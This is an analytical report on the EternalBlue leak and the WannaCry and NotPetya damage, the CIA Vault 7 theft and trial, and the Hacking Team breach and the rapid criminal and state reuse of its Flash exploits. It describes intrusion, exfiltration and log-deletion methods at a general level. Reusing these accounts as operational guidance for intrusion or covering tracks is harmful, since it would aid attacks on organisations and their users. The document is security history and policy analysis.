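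In December 2017 the US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry. At a White House briefing, Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, cited technical links to earlier North Korean tools, infrastructure and working habits, but said he could not share some of the evidence. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed with it. Symantec had already linked the attack to Lazarus, a hacking group connected to North Korea, after finding Lazarus malware on the network of an early victim. According to DW, Symantec also thought the attack looked more like ordinary cybercrime than a state operation. The attackers probably earned little, because victims soon warned each other that paying the ransom did not unlock their files.

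### NotPetya

NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but its makers' purpose was to damage Ukraine. They had no way to track the decryption keys, so they could not have restored a victim's files. They had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre.

The attackers first planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. On 27 June they used the backdoor to put NotPetya on those firms' computers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the malware then spread inside each network. NotPetya used EternalBlue to infect unpatched machines, and it used Mimikatz, a tool already common among hackers, to copy passwords from an infected computer's memory and log in to other machines, including patched ones.

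NotPetya was apparently meant to spread only through internal networks. But a multinational company's network can span the world, and an infected office in Ukraine was enough to bring down computers on other continents. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which it did in ten days. The drug maker Merck could not supply some vaccines. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, went about a week without the computers it used for surgery, cardiology and other critical services.

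The United States and Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018 (Meyer, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*, 2018). In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) lists four of them as developers of parts of NotPetya. These are accusations that no court has tested at trial.

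### Company losses

Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, searched company filings and newspapers for losses from NotPetya and found figures for eight listed firms. Some of these firms had given lower figures at first. Knake recorded early figures for Maersk, FedEx and Mondelez, and CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* did the same for Merck. Later estimates for two firms were much higher. Verisk, an insurance data company, put FedEx's loss at about $1 billion, and an Irregular Warfare Initiative article put Merck's at $1.7 billion, based on insurance data.

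| Company | Early figure ($m) | Crosignani and colleagues ($m) | Later estimate ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | 310 | 670 | About 1,700 |
| FedEx | 300 | 400 | About 1,000 |
| Maersk | 200–300 | 300 | – |
| Mondelez | About 150 | 180 | – |
| Reckitt Benckiser | – | 117 | – |
| Nuance | – | 92 | – |
| Beiersdorf | – | 43 | – |
| WPP | – | 15 | – |

The economists' figures add up to about $1.8 billion. Company filings are fairly good evidence, because American rules require listed firms to tell investors about events that seriously affect their business. But the figures cover only part of the damage, because the economists left out government agencies, hospitals and every firm in Ukraine, the country that NotPetya hit hardest. Some reported losses were only delays. Beiersdorf, for example, moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next.

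The same study estimates that customers of the eight firms lost another $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the direct losses. Customers with few other suppliers were hit hardest. The estimate comes from a statistical comparison with similar firms, and no company reported the loss as such. Still, it suggests that counting only direct victims misses most of the cost.

### Where the $10 billion comes from

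Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, traces the usual figure for NotPetya's total cost, $10 billion, to a White House estimate that reached the public through a 2018 article in *Wired*. The figure did not come from adding up losses like these. Johansmeyer considers it the most credible one available, mainly because it came from the White House.

Other estimates give it little independent support. Researchers at the think tank Rand produced a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, which Johansmeyer excludes as too wide to be useful. The remaining estimates lie between $8 billion and $10 billion, and he finds their closeness reassuring. But Johansmeyer himself had earlier given the same $8 billion figure in an off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. Such agreement is weak evidence, since later writers often repeat an earlier figure. Others likewise republished the standard WannaCry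 estimate of $4 billion, which came from Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk.

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Johansmeyer tried to reproduce the White House's $10 billion estimate by adding up losses. The known company losses, plus an estimate of up to $560 million for Ukraine, came to $4.9 billion. He assumed that victims who published no figure had lost little, which is reasonable for large listed companies but less so for small firms and public bodies. The losses that Crosignani and colleagues estimated for the victims' customers are larger than the difference between the two totals, but nobody knows whether the White House counted such losses. The most precise defensible estimate seems to be a range from $5 billion to $10 billion or somewhat more.

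It is doubtful that NotPetya was the costliest cyberattack in history, though officials and journalists have often called it that. Nine of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list cost more when adjusted for inflation, including the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000. But several of those estimates come from one firm, mi2g, which other specialists accused of exaggerating.

Johansmeyer, who is also a reinsurance broker, argues that the world economy absorbed NotPetya easily. He is right in money terms, but a global total doesn't show how unevenly the harm fell. It also omits harms with no obvious price, such as a hospital's doctors being unable to look up patients' histories for a week.

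### How much of this the leak caused

At the December 2017 briefing, a reporter asked Bossert how much the NSA was to blame for WannaCry. "Not at all," he replied. He said the North Koreans had taken a vulnerability and "modified it into a weapon". This overstates their role, because the NSA had already turned the vulnerability into a working exploit. The North Koreans added the ransomware and the ability to spread automatically. When another reporter asked whether the attack would have been much weaker without the leak, Bossert talked about the government's process for disclosing flaws and did not answer the question.

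Symantec's research provides the best evidence of how much EternalBlue added to WannaCry's damage. Earlier in 2017, before the leak, the attackers had used an almost identical version of WannaCry in a few targeted attacks, differing only in that it spread with stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue. SC Media reported that on 10 February it spread from one computer to more than 100 inside a network in two minutes. But it did not spread from one organisation to the next, and hardly anyone noticed it. Three months later, with EternalBlue added, it reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

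This is close to a natural experiment, though imperfect. The attackers may have deliberately limited the early version to a few targets, and without the leak they might have written their own exploit by studying Microsoft's March patch. Worms of this kind do not require a leak from an intelligence agency, since Conficker spread through SMB in 2008. But Check Point knew of no SMB attack of comparable size in the nine years between Conficker and WannaCry, which suggests that a good enough exploit was hard to get before the leak supplied one for free.

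Ransomware was already a serious problem for hospitals without EternalBlue. In October 2016, an attack led one NHS trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, to cancel 2,800 appointments. WannaCry caused perhaps seven times as many cancellations but disrupted 80 trusts, so the harm to a typical trust was smaller. EternalBlue let the attackers hit all of them on the same day.

The strongest argument against blaming the leak is that a patch already existed. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected could have prevented the infection, and any firm that still had unpatched machines when NotPetya struck on 27 June had ignored both Microsoft's patch and the warning from WannaCry. Before either attack, Tentler said that the owners of infected machines "don't care about computers". But Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms put off updates for fear of breaking the software they depend on.

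Blaming only the unpatched computers also leaves out the fact that the patch itself resulted from the theft. If nobody had stolen EternalBlue, Windows users would probably have had neither the patch nor a publicly available exploit to defend against. Both the leak and the unpatched computers made the damage possible. It seems fair to attribute most of WannaCry's spread to the leak, and also to say that prompt patching would have prevented most of it.

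NotPetya's damage is harder to attribute to the leaked exploit. The GRU got into Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc, which had nothing to do with the NSA. It also had Mimikatz for stealing passwords, and the February version of WannaCry had already spread quickly across a network using stolen passwords alone. Without EternalBlue, NotPetya would very likely still have wrecked many Ukrainian networks and some multinational ones.

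The exploit nevertheless made the passwords more useful. NotPetya could use stolen passwords only if the infected computer had some in memory that worked on other machines. If it had none, EternalBlue could carry NotPetya to other unpatched machines until it reached one that an administrator had logged in to. It could then enter patched machines too, using the administrator's password. One unpatched computer could therefore endanger a network in which nearly every other machine was patched. Crosignani and colleagues believe that NotPetya could not have spread so easily without the leaked code.

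Measuring the leak's share of the damage would require knowing which method infected each machine, and no published figures for the victims break the damage down that way. The $10 billion therefore estimates the cost of a Russian attack, and only some unknown part of it resulted from the NSA's failure to keep EternalBlue secret.

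## Vault 7: the CIA's own inquiry into an insider theft

On 7 March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, the anti-secrecy group WikiLeaks began publishing files from the CIA's hacking unit in a series it called Vault 7. The leak did not lead to a worm like WannaCry, but the CIA considers it the largest data loss in its history.

This theft is much better documented in public than the NSA's. A jury convicted the thief, a former CIA programmer named Joshua Schulte, and part of the agency's own inquiry is public. The CIA finished its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) seven months after WikiLeaks' first release and meant it for internal use. Senator Ron Wyden released a heavily redacted copy in June 2020, according to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*. In much of the report the agency admits its failures, and such admissions are easier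 to believe than a defence would be. The report is less reliable on what Schulte took, because the CIA had kept so few records of what its staff did.

### The theft

Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which carries out the CIA's hacking operations, according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). He wrote hacking tools and for a time was an administrator of the software in which the developers kept their work, including Stash, which held source code, and Confluence, an internal wiki. The software ran on DevLAN, a closed network with about 200 users and no internet connection.

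*United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2022), a transcript of the closing arguments at his second trial, gives the fullest account of what Schulte did. In March 2016, managers moved him to another branch after a feud with a colleague, and he lost control of some projects. On 14 April he asked to get back his rights over one of them. After four refusals, he used his administrator's powers to restore them himself. A colleague quickly noticed, and that weekend the CIA took administrator rights away from all the developers and changed the passwords. On Monday managers gave Schulte a written warning.

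The response was fast but incomplete. Schulte had left an administrator session open on one server since the Friday. The staff who changed that server's password also left his personal access key in place, as the government's forensic expert, Patrick Leedom, testified in Southern District Reporters' *Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020).

On Wednesday 20 April Schulte learned that the wiki was about to move to a server he could not reach. Prosecutors said that he returned the wiki's server that evening to a saved copy from 16 April, when his old access still worked, and used that access to reach a folder of backups. He copied the backups of 3 March, undid the change to the server and deleted log files. The server was in its earlier state for about 75 minutes. Prosecutors said he then sent the files to WikiLeaks from home, using anonymity software that WikiLeaks recommended, and wiped his computer's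 drives by 5 May.

The program that made the backups had left some data missing and some unlinked, and the best evidence was that the files on WikiLeaks had the same errors. An FBI computer scientist also dated the published data to between the afternoon of 2 March and the early morning of 3 March, which fitted the backup Schulte had copied.

### The trials

The first jury, in March 2020, convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the espionage and hacking charges. He represented himself at the second trial, in 2022, and focused on gaps in the forensic evidence. Prosecutors conceded that they had no record of him logging in to the wiki's server during those 75 minutes, no copy command and no trace of a transfer to WikiLeaks. They argued that the evidence was missing because he had deleted it.

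Some of his objections were weak. He told the jury that at least 200 gigabytes could hardly have crossed the network in 75 minutes. That would take about 44 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office network of the time could manage, although he complained that nobody had shown how fast DevLAN was. He also pointed to a door record that placed him near a bathroom at 5:45 p.m., but someone had opened the backup files at 5:42 and 5:43, which left him time to walk there from his desk.

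His better argument was that the backup folder may never have been locked, so any of the 200 users could have copied it. The records of who had permission to open it no longer existed. But this did not explain why he had rolled back the server and deleted the logs that evening. In July 2022 the jury convicted him of all the espionage and hacking charges. A year later the judge, Jesse Furman, threw out a related obstruction conviction but upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023).

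Prosecutors said that Schulte acted from anger and wounded pride. Twelve days before the theft, he had told CIA security staff that his managers deserved "some kind of punishment". Schulte replied that witnesses had described him as calm and that a colleague had called him patriotic and hostile to leakers. He also said that a thief would have kept quiet afterwards, whereas he took his complaints almost to the top of the agency. Revenge still seems the most likely motive, but the verdict is stronger evidence of the theft than of the reason for it, because the jury did not have to decide on a motive.

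After a third jury convicted Schulte over images of child sexual abuse found on his computer, Furman sentenced him on 1 February 2024 to 40 years in prison, including more than six for the images. *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes this as the longest sentence for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying. The longest sentence a civilian court had previously given a leaker was 63 months. Prosecutors had sought a life sentence and compared Schulte with Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, who spied for Russia.

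He had also kept leaking after his arrest. Rebuilding the CIA's network could not stop him from disclosing what he remembered. Using phones smuggled into jail, he sent a reporter classified details about the agency's hacking groups, and he drafted tweets attributing to the CIA a piece of malware that a security company had already found.

### How much he took

The Task Force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. DevLAN had no user monitoring, so investigators relied largely on what someone could have copied. They described their conclusions about the scope and timing of the loss as "educated assumptions".

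Later evidence suggests the amount taken was in the lower part of the range. Schulte put the backups at 200 gigabytes or more. emptywheel's *The Other Things the Press Missed by Ignoring the Schulte Prosecution* (2020) cites trial evidence that he had tried to make sure a terabyte of data transferred properly, and adds that the CIA later became more certain of the amount.

Whether he got the "Gold" folder matters more than how many gigabytes he took. The folder held the final versions of every tool developed on DevLAN, with their source code. Fortune (2017) reported WikiLeaks' claim that its collection gave its holder "the entire hacking capacity of the CIA". The Task Force concluded that WikiLeaks had everything in Stash and Confluence, but assessed with "moderate confidence" that it did not have Gold.

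The CIA investigators gave three reasons for thinking that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder. The folder was better protected, its size of several terabytes made it harder to take out, and WikiLeaks had published material from Stash even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. The last reason is the weakest, because WikiLeaks had said it would hold back usable weapons and might have avoided Gold's contents deliberately. Evidence from the later trial supports the conclusion better than that argument does. It traced the leak to backups of the developers' software, which a thief could copy without opening Gold.

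Prosecutors told the jury that Schulte had stolen "the entirety" of the CIA's hacking capabilities. If the Task Force was right, he took the development records, including a great deal of source code, but not the finished tools.

### The failures behind it

DevLAN was certified and accredited, and it met every security requirement the CIA had at the time, though those requirements were inadequate. The agency monitored users on its main office network but had been slow to monitor them on its "mission systems", the separate networks where staff did operational work. No single officer had the power to make all the mission systems secure.

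The theft went unnoticed mainly because of the lack of monitoring. The CIA learned of it only when WikiLeaks announced it ten and a half months later. Unnamed officials told reporters in March 2017 that they had known of a breach since late 2016, but the Task Force, which had better access to the agency's records, concluded otherwise. It wrote that if the thief had worked for a foreign state that published nothing, the CIA might still have been unaware of the loss. It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

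The CIA did not compartment most of its sensitive tools, meaning that it did not limit each tool to the people who needed it. For example, after Schulte lost his administrator's rights to the project he had fought over, he could no longer change its code without review, but he could still read and use all of it. Old data also stayed available to users indefinitely, so one evening's theft could include years of work. WikiLeaks said its files ran from 2013 to 2016.

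Staff shared administrator passwords, and according to the prosecutors some were on a wiki page that a whole branch could read. Sharing passwords makes a break-in easier and makes it harder to prove who was responsible. The unit also had no effective controls on removable media such as thumb drives. Schulte told the jury that prosecutors had never explained which device he used to get the files past the armed guards. Better controls might have identified the device or stopped him.

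The Task Force also criticised the unit for having no "mitigation packages", meaning plans for limiting the damage if a tool became public. The NSA had warned Microsoft before EternalBlue was leaked, but Cisco learned of one flaw in its equipment by studying the files on WikiLeaks. The flaw affected 318 models of its network switches, and Cisco had no patch ready when it told customers.

Managers, security officers, medical staff and personnel officers each knew something about employees who might be a risk, but they did not always combine what they knew. The CIA's regular security reviews of people with special computer access covered administrators of the main office network but left out people with such access to mission systems, including the developers in Schulte's group.

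Recommendation A5 was to set stricter rules for zero-day exploits and offensive tools than for other classified information, because the threat to them was "exceptional". The CIA was to use physical and technical barriers to separate the tools, the knowledge behind them and the people who worked on them, and to give access only to those with a strict need to know. This is sensible advice for anyone who holds exploits, including AI developers. But it would have stopped Schulte only if it had also covered the backups, since separating the tools does little good if an administrator can open one folder that holds copies of them all.

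Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the government's basic cybersecurity rules because it expected them to exceed the requirements. Wyden called the exemption a mistake. The failures generally support his view, although some of the measures he asked about, such as protection against phishing emails, would have made no difference against an insider on a closed network.

### Why no WannaCry followed

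Most of what WikiLeaks published was text. The CIA described the material as user guides, training guides and "limited source code". The first release contained no working cyberweapons, according to Federal Times' *Inside Vault 7*. Anyone who wanted to use a Vault 7 tool usually had to build it from a description, whereas EternalBlue was leaked as a finished exploit that criminals could use within days.

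A skilled attacker can sometimes exploit a flaw from a description alone, as the Cisco flaw suggests. It affected widely used equipment that attackers could reach over a network, so it was probably the Vault 7 flaw most similar to EternalBlue. Within two weeks of the first release, Cisco told customers how to protect themselves, before anyone had used the flaw to cause comparable damage.

Many of the CIA's tools were also unsuited to a worm. Schulte's branch built some of them for operations in which someone with access to the target's computer helped install the software. One of his own projects, Brutal Kangaroo, used infected thumb drives to get into computers with no network connection. Another tool turned a television into a listening device after someone plugged in a USB stick. Krebs on Security (2017) described some of the exploits as apparently limited but called the CIA's methodical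 work in finding them impressive. Apple said it had already fixed many of the flaws affecting its phones.

WikiLeaks' choices seem to have mattered most. If the Task Force was right that WikiLeaks had all of Stash, it had far more source code than it published. WikiLeaks said it would withhold the "armed" weapons until there was agreement on how to disarm and publish them. The Shadow Brokers showed no such concern and released complete kits. The errors in the stolen backups may also have made the CIA's code harder to use, since prosecutors blamed them for the ten months WikiLeaks took to start publishing.

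In November 2017 WikiLeaks published the source code of Hive, the system through which CIA malware communicated with its operators. Four years later, researchers found attackers using a new backdoor based on that code. Hive could not break into anything by itself, so its release was never likely to cause an attack like WannaCry. If WikiLeaks had published more source code, particularly for exploits, more attacks would probably have followed, though the design of many of the tools would have kept most of those attacks small.

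The lack of a visible outbreak also doesn't prove that nobody used the rest. emptywheel has long argued that the files WikiLeaks kept back were much more important than those it published, and that it may have shared them selectively. No public evidence shows that WikiLeaks shared them this way.

### What the leak cost the CIA

The CIA itself suffered the heaviest known losses from Vault 7, whereas the EternalBlue leak did most of its measurable harm to hospitals and companies. Even without a working copy of a hacking tool, a foreign security service can use the tool's manual to search its own computers for signs of it, and may then work out who installed it. Symantec, for example, matched the leaked documents to a group of hackers it had tracked since 2014, whose tools had been used against 40 targets in 16 countries.

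Sean Roche, a senior CIA official, testified that the agency had to pull out of "the vast majority" of its hacking operations overnight. IOL's *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems* refers more cautiously to "some" intelligence operations. A CIA audit counted 91 compromised tools out of more than 500, but this doesn't rule out Roche's broader claim. He explained that the leak had exposed the techniques the CIA used to keep its operations hidden, and losing a shared technique can endanger tools that never appeared in the files.

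The FBI seized all of DevLAN, and developers had to rewrite tools and rebuild much of what they had lost. People who had helped the CIA get its software onto foreign networks were at risk of exposure. Prosecutors said their lives were in danger, but the public record does not show whether anyone was caught or killed.

The CIA's deputy director put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in a letter to the court, according to emptywheel's *Claiming Josh Schulte’s Leaks Cost CIA 100s of Millions*. That is far less than the usual estimates for WannaCry or NotPetya, but it mostly measures what one agency had to spend, rather than what the lost intelligence was worth. The CIA was also the victim and gave the figure in support of a request for a life sentence, and the classified statement that accompanied it remains sealed. At the sentencing, Furman said that the full extent of the damage would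 probably never be known, but that he had no doubt it was "massive" (Fortune, 2024).

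## Hacking Team: a private company's archive made public

Thirteen months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, an intruder published most of the data on the servers of Hacking Team, a surveillance vendor in Milan. The archive of about 400 gigabytes contained exploits for six zero-day vulnerabilities, according to ax330d's *Hacking Team Exploits Summary*. Criminals were using one of the exploits within two days. The archive also included the company's emails, which show in unusual detail how a private firm buys exploits.

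### How the company got its exploits

Hacking Team sold Remote Control System, spyware that let police and intelligence agencies monitor people's computers and phones. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Day Exploits Leaked in Hacking Team Breach* lists the client countries named in the files, including Italy, Spain and the United States but also Sudan, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The company had always denied working with totalitarian governments, and after the leak it denied breaking any law.

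Hacking Team needed exploits to install its spyware on targets' devices, and it had trouble finding them. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, examined the company's emails about buying exploits. Many sellers dealt only with governments, so the company relied on small or little-known suppliers. It considered the well-known French seller VUPEN overpriced and suspected it of keeping its best work for a competitor. It also appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit.

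Hacking Team's most useful supplier was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who specialised in Adobe Flash, the browser add-on that then played much of the web's video and animation. Toropov charged between $35,000 and $45,000 for an exploit that he could also sell to others, and about three times as much for an exclusive one. The company tested its first purchase for three days before accepting it, and paid in monthly instalments that would stop if Adobe patched the flaw.

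In January 2014 the company paid Toropov $40,000 for an exploit for the flaw later catalogued as CVE-2015-5119. Staff worried that the flaw was so similar to another they had bought from him that Adobe would find both when it fixed either. Toropov told them that Adobe never looked for similar bugs. He was right in this case, since Adobe fixed the other flaw in April 2015 and missed CVE-2015-5119. That month Hacking Team bought a third exploit, which a patch disabled within weeks. Toropov replaced it under warranty with an exploit for CVE-2015-5122.

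Exploits for other products cost more. The company paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit, and a broker told it that an exclusive exploit for Apple's phones could fetch more than $1 million. Tsyrklevich warns that such quoted prices are a poor guide to value, because sellers have an incentive to ask for a lot and many exploits never sell.

The leak also harmed some of these suppliers. Hacking Team's staff often forwarded encrypted messages without encryption, so the archive included the catalogue of a broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International. In *Vulnerabilities Brokerage International's zero-day portfolio*, Tsyrklevich (2015) believed the catalogue was the most complete list of zero-days ever made public. It did not include the exploits themselves, but he thought some descriptions were specific enough for a reader to find the flaw.

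### The break-in

On 5 July 2015 the intruder took over Hacking Team's Twitter account and posted a link to the files. A hacker known as Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility. He had published files from the company's main competitor, Gamma International, a year earlier.

He explained his methods and motives in a guide published in April 2016. According to Motherboard (2016), he wrote that he got in through a zero-day, spied on the system administrators until he had their passwords, and used these to reach the source code on a separate network. He estimated that the work took about 100 hours over six weeks. He wanted to stop a company that helped governments spy on journalists and activists, and he called himself an "anarchist revolutionary".

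Nobody could check this account at the time, but Italian court papers later supported much of it. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* takes its dates from those papers, which are sealed. Phineas Fisher broke in on 22 May. On 6 June he got into the administrators' computers and took 290 gigabytes, most of the data he eventually stole. He reached the development network on 21 June and copied the source code on 4 July.

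According to the papers, the way in was an out-of-date firewall and remote-access system, whereas Fisher wrote that it was a zero-day. Both accounts may be right. An update would not have fixed a zero-day, but Hacking Team could have switched the old system off. It had already installed a newer firewall, and a former employee said that only one person still used the old one.

The company's founder, David Vincenzetti, accused five former employees of the theft. After three years the judge called this theory "completely groundless". She also concluded that somebody inside Hacking Team had connected to the network of one accused man's new company the day after the attack, in a clumsy attempt to plant evidence against him.

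The investigators' other lead was the bitcoin that had paid for the intruder's servers. They traced it to an American who said he had never heard of the company, according to Motherboard's *Italian Prosecutor Makes Request to Close Hacking Team Investigation*. Fisher later told Motherboard that he had stolen the bitcoin from a website, and he knew details that were only in the court papers. In Reuters' *U.S. says did everything possible to help Italy cyber investigation* (2017), an Italian judicial source complained that American officials had not handed over a key suspect's computer, but the US Justice Department said it had done everything it could. The judge closed the case in July 2018. The court never learned who the intruder was, but she described his motives as "certainly political and ideological".

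### From publication to attack

The files became public on Sunday, 5 July. Threatpost (2015) reported that word of the Flash flaw CVE-2015-5119 was spreading by Monday afternoon. On Tuesday the security companies Trend Micro and Symantec confirmed the flaw, and Symantec showed that the exploit worked on a fully updated copy of Flash. Adobe said the same day that it had seen no reports of attacks.

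By Tuesday night researchers had found the exploit in three exploit kits, Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear. An exploit kit is a package that criminals put on a website to attack visitors' browsers, even if the visitors don't click on anything or download a file. Some of these attacks installed the ransomware Cryptowall, according to SecurityWeek's *Flash Player Zero-Day Leaked in Hacking Team Breach Exploited in the Wild*. Adobe released a patch on Wednesday 8 July.

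Two days later, somebody noticed CVE-2015-5122 in the same archive. In *CVE-2015-5122 (HackingTeam 0d two)* (2015), the French researcher Kafeine recorded when each exploit kit adopted the vulnerability.

| Event | CVE-2015-5119 | CVE-2015-5122 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team gets the exploit | January 2014 | May 2015 |
| Archive published | 5 July 2015 | 5 July 2015 |
| Flaw noticed in the archive | 6 July | 10 July |
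| In Angler | By 7 July | 11 July |
| In Neutrino | By 7 July | 13 July |
| In Nuclear | By 7 July | 14 July, hours before the patch |
| Patch | 8 July | 14 July |

Adobe fixed the first flaw two days after people noticed it and the second after four days, but Angler's makers had an exploit ready before each fix. The second exploit had been in a public archive for five days before anyone announced it. Anyone who found it in that time and kept quiet could have used it without competition.

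*Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (2015), by an analyst at the security company F-Secure who signs as Patricia, reports that Flash attacks rose from 6 to 9 July, fell about two days after the patch, and rose again when Angler added the second exploit. These figures come from F-Secure's own detections, so they are better evidence of when attacks happened than of how many there were in total.

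The Windows flaws caused less trouble. The archive held exploits for two flaws in a component that handles fonts, and neither could break into a computer from outside. Microsoft considered the risk from the first flaw limited for this reason, but LevelBlue found that Hacking Team had packaged an exploit for it with the Flash exploit. Together they formed an exploit chain that took an attacker through the browser and into the rest of the computer. Microsoft patched the first flaw in July. Trend Micro's researchers did not find the second until 20 July, more than two weeks after the archive came out, and Microsoft released a patch outside its monthly schedule, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days [updated]* (2015).

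### Exploits with instructions

Malwarebytes, a security company, said the first Flash attacks were among the fastest it knew of to follow the disclosure of a flaw. In a statement quoted by Elsio Pinto, it said Hacking Team's detailed instructions were a possible reason.

A supplier's exploit has to work for customers who did not write it, so it tends to come with clean code and a manual. The leaked exploit ran on Windows and Mac computers and in all the main browsers. An accompanying document explained the flaw and called it "the most beautiful Flash bug" of the previous four years. The demonstration version harmlessly opened the computer's calculator to show that the exploit worked, and a criminal only had to replace the calculator with another program.

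Some attackers only copied the leaked material. Malwarebytes' *Chinese Actors Copy and Paste HackingTeam Zero-Days in Site Hack* (2015) describes an attack on a Chinese website in which the attackers copied the entire demonstration page, including the button for running the calculator. One malicious file on a server linked to the attack had more than 40,000 recorded downloads, though this does not necessarily mean that 40,000 computers were infected.

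The instructions probably mattered most to attackers like these. The makers of the big exploit kits, by contrast, were experts who repackaged the code to suit their own needs, and they had other help. Kafeine told Threatpost that somebody had added the exploit to Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, before it reached the kits. It is unclear how much time the manual saved them. The archive gave attackers both manuals and working code, whereas Vault 7 consisted mostly of manuals.

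### Attacks before the leak

Adobe's statement that it knew of no attacks was soon out of date. SecurityWeek's *Hacking Team's Flash Player Zero-Day Spotted in Attacks Prior to Breach* reports that Trend Micro found somebody had used a very similar exploit against people in South Korea and Japan. One Korean user had received emails with documents that linked to a malicious site, and others had visited the site from 22 June, nearly two weeks before the files became public.

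Trend Micro believed that the attack came from Hacking Team's own software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Leaked Hacking Team Flaw Used in Attacks Before Sunday Doxing* inferred that the company had probably sold the exploit to a customer, who then used it. This is the most likely explanation, but Toropov had kept the right to sell the exploit to others, and another buyer might have had nearly the same code. Nothing connects the intruder with these attacks, and spying on a few people in Korea and Japan would hardly have served his purpose. The dates don't rule him out, though, since he had been inside the network for a month by then.

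### Chinese espionage groups

State-linked spies began using the exploits almost as fast as criminals did. On 8 July, the day of the first patch, a group known as UPS or APT3 used CVE-2015-5119 in a phishing attack on the US government, according to Unit 42's *APT Group UPS Targets US Government with Hacking Team Flash Exploit* (2015). Another group, Wekby, believed to be Chinese according to SecurityWeek, sent emails with the subject "Important: Flash update" while Adobe was preparing the real update. In August, the security company Zscaler found a Chinese group using the leaked exploits against a financial firm, as Desai reported in *Chinese Cyber Espionage APT Group Leveraging Recently Leaked Hacking Team Exploits* (2015).

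Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, examined how several espionage operators came to use the two Flash exploits so quickly. After comparing the operators' attacks, they concluded that an unknown party had done most of the preparation, building at least two tools for producing attack files from the leaked exploits and sharing them with multiple operators believed to be in China. They call such a supplier a "digital quartermaster", a term the security company FireEye had used earlier after finding that 11 apparently separate campaigns shared malware, code and digital certificates.

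An inference like this is difficult because all the attackers started from the same public code. Two attacks can look alike simply because both groups downloaded the archive, so the evidence has to come from features the attackers added themselves.

Unit 42's analysis of the UPS group's attack shows how to distinguish code copied from the leak from evidence of a common author. Five of the six parts of the group's Flash file had the same names as parts of Hacking Team's exploit, and an error message was also the same. These matches came from the leak. But the code that ran after the exploit had worked was 99% similar to code from an earlier UPS attack, which points to a common author.

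If two groups' files share additions of this kind, the files probably have a common source. A central supplier could have provided them, one group could have copied from the other, or both could have bought from the same dealer. FireEye's earlier finding makes a central supplier more plausible. Moran and Koehl did not identify the supplier, and the operators' location is a judgement, so the study's evidence for shared tools is much stronger than its evidence for any role of the Chinese state.

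The leak also drew interest from outside China. Kaspersky found that Darkhotel, a group known for spying on guests through hotel Wi-Fi, had used a leaked Flash exploit, according to a release carried by Eye of Riyadh.

### A small company with a political enemy

Fisher's attack on Gamma International in 2014 gave Hacking Team a year's warning that somebody was targeting companies like it, but its managers changed little. Daniele Milan, the chief operations manager, told investigators that nobody had the job of updating software, and that the company had avoided tight security because it would slow down development. Administrators had connected the separate development network to the rest of the company's network, reportedly to save themselves a walk to another floor. Fisher used this link to reach the source code.

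The CIA's hacking unit also had poor internal controls, but it took an insider to get its files past armed guards. Hacking Team was a small firm connected to the internet, so it had to keep out everyone who disliked it. Its exploits were not especially valuable on the market, but that did not protect it, because Fisher wanted to ruin the company rather than sell its exploits. The emails were at least as useful for that purpose.

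Fisher's motive also affected who was harmed, because it led him to publish everything. Any criminal could then use the Flash exploits, but Adobe could also fix the flaws within days. If he had sold the exploits quietly, as an employee of the contractor Trenchant later did with his employer's, Flash users would have been exposed for much longer. Fisher told Motherboard that the real threat was "all the government hacking tools that are still secret". CVE-2015-5119 supports his argument, since Hacking Team had kept it for 18 months and somebody was already using it. But he could have told Adobe first and published after the patch. Patching Flash also did not address the leak of the spyware itself. About 80% of its source code was now public, according to CCDCOE's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, and government hackers and criminals have since used parts of it.

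Immediately after the leak, Hacking Team told its customers to stop using its products. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union predicted that the company would not survive, but it was still in business when Fisher published his guide nine months later. Vincenzetti eventually declared the company dead, and Motherboard's *Hacking Team Founder* attributes its end to the breach.

The business continued as Memento Labs. In October 2025 Kaspersky linked the company to a spying campaign that used a zero-day in Google's Chrome browser. Its new spyware, Dante, was probably used against organisations in Russia and Belarus, according to The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*. Memento's chief told TechCrunch that only two of Hacking Team's original employees still worked there, and indicated that the company had fewer than 100 customers.

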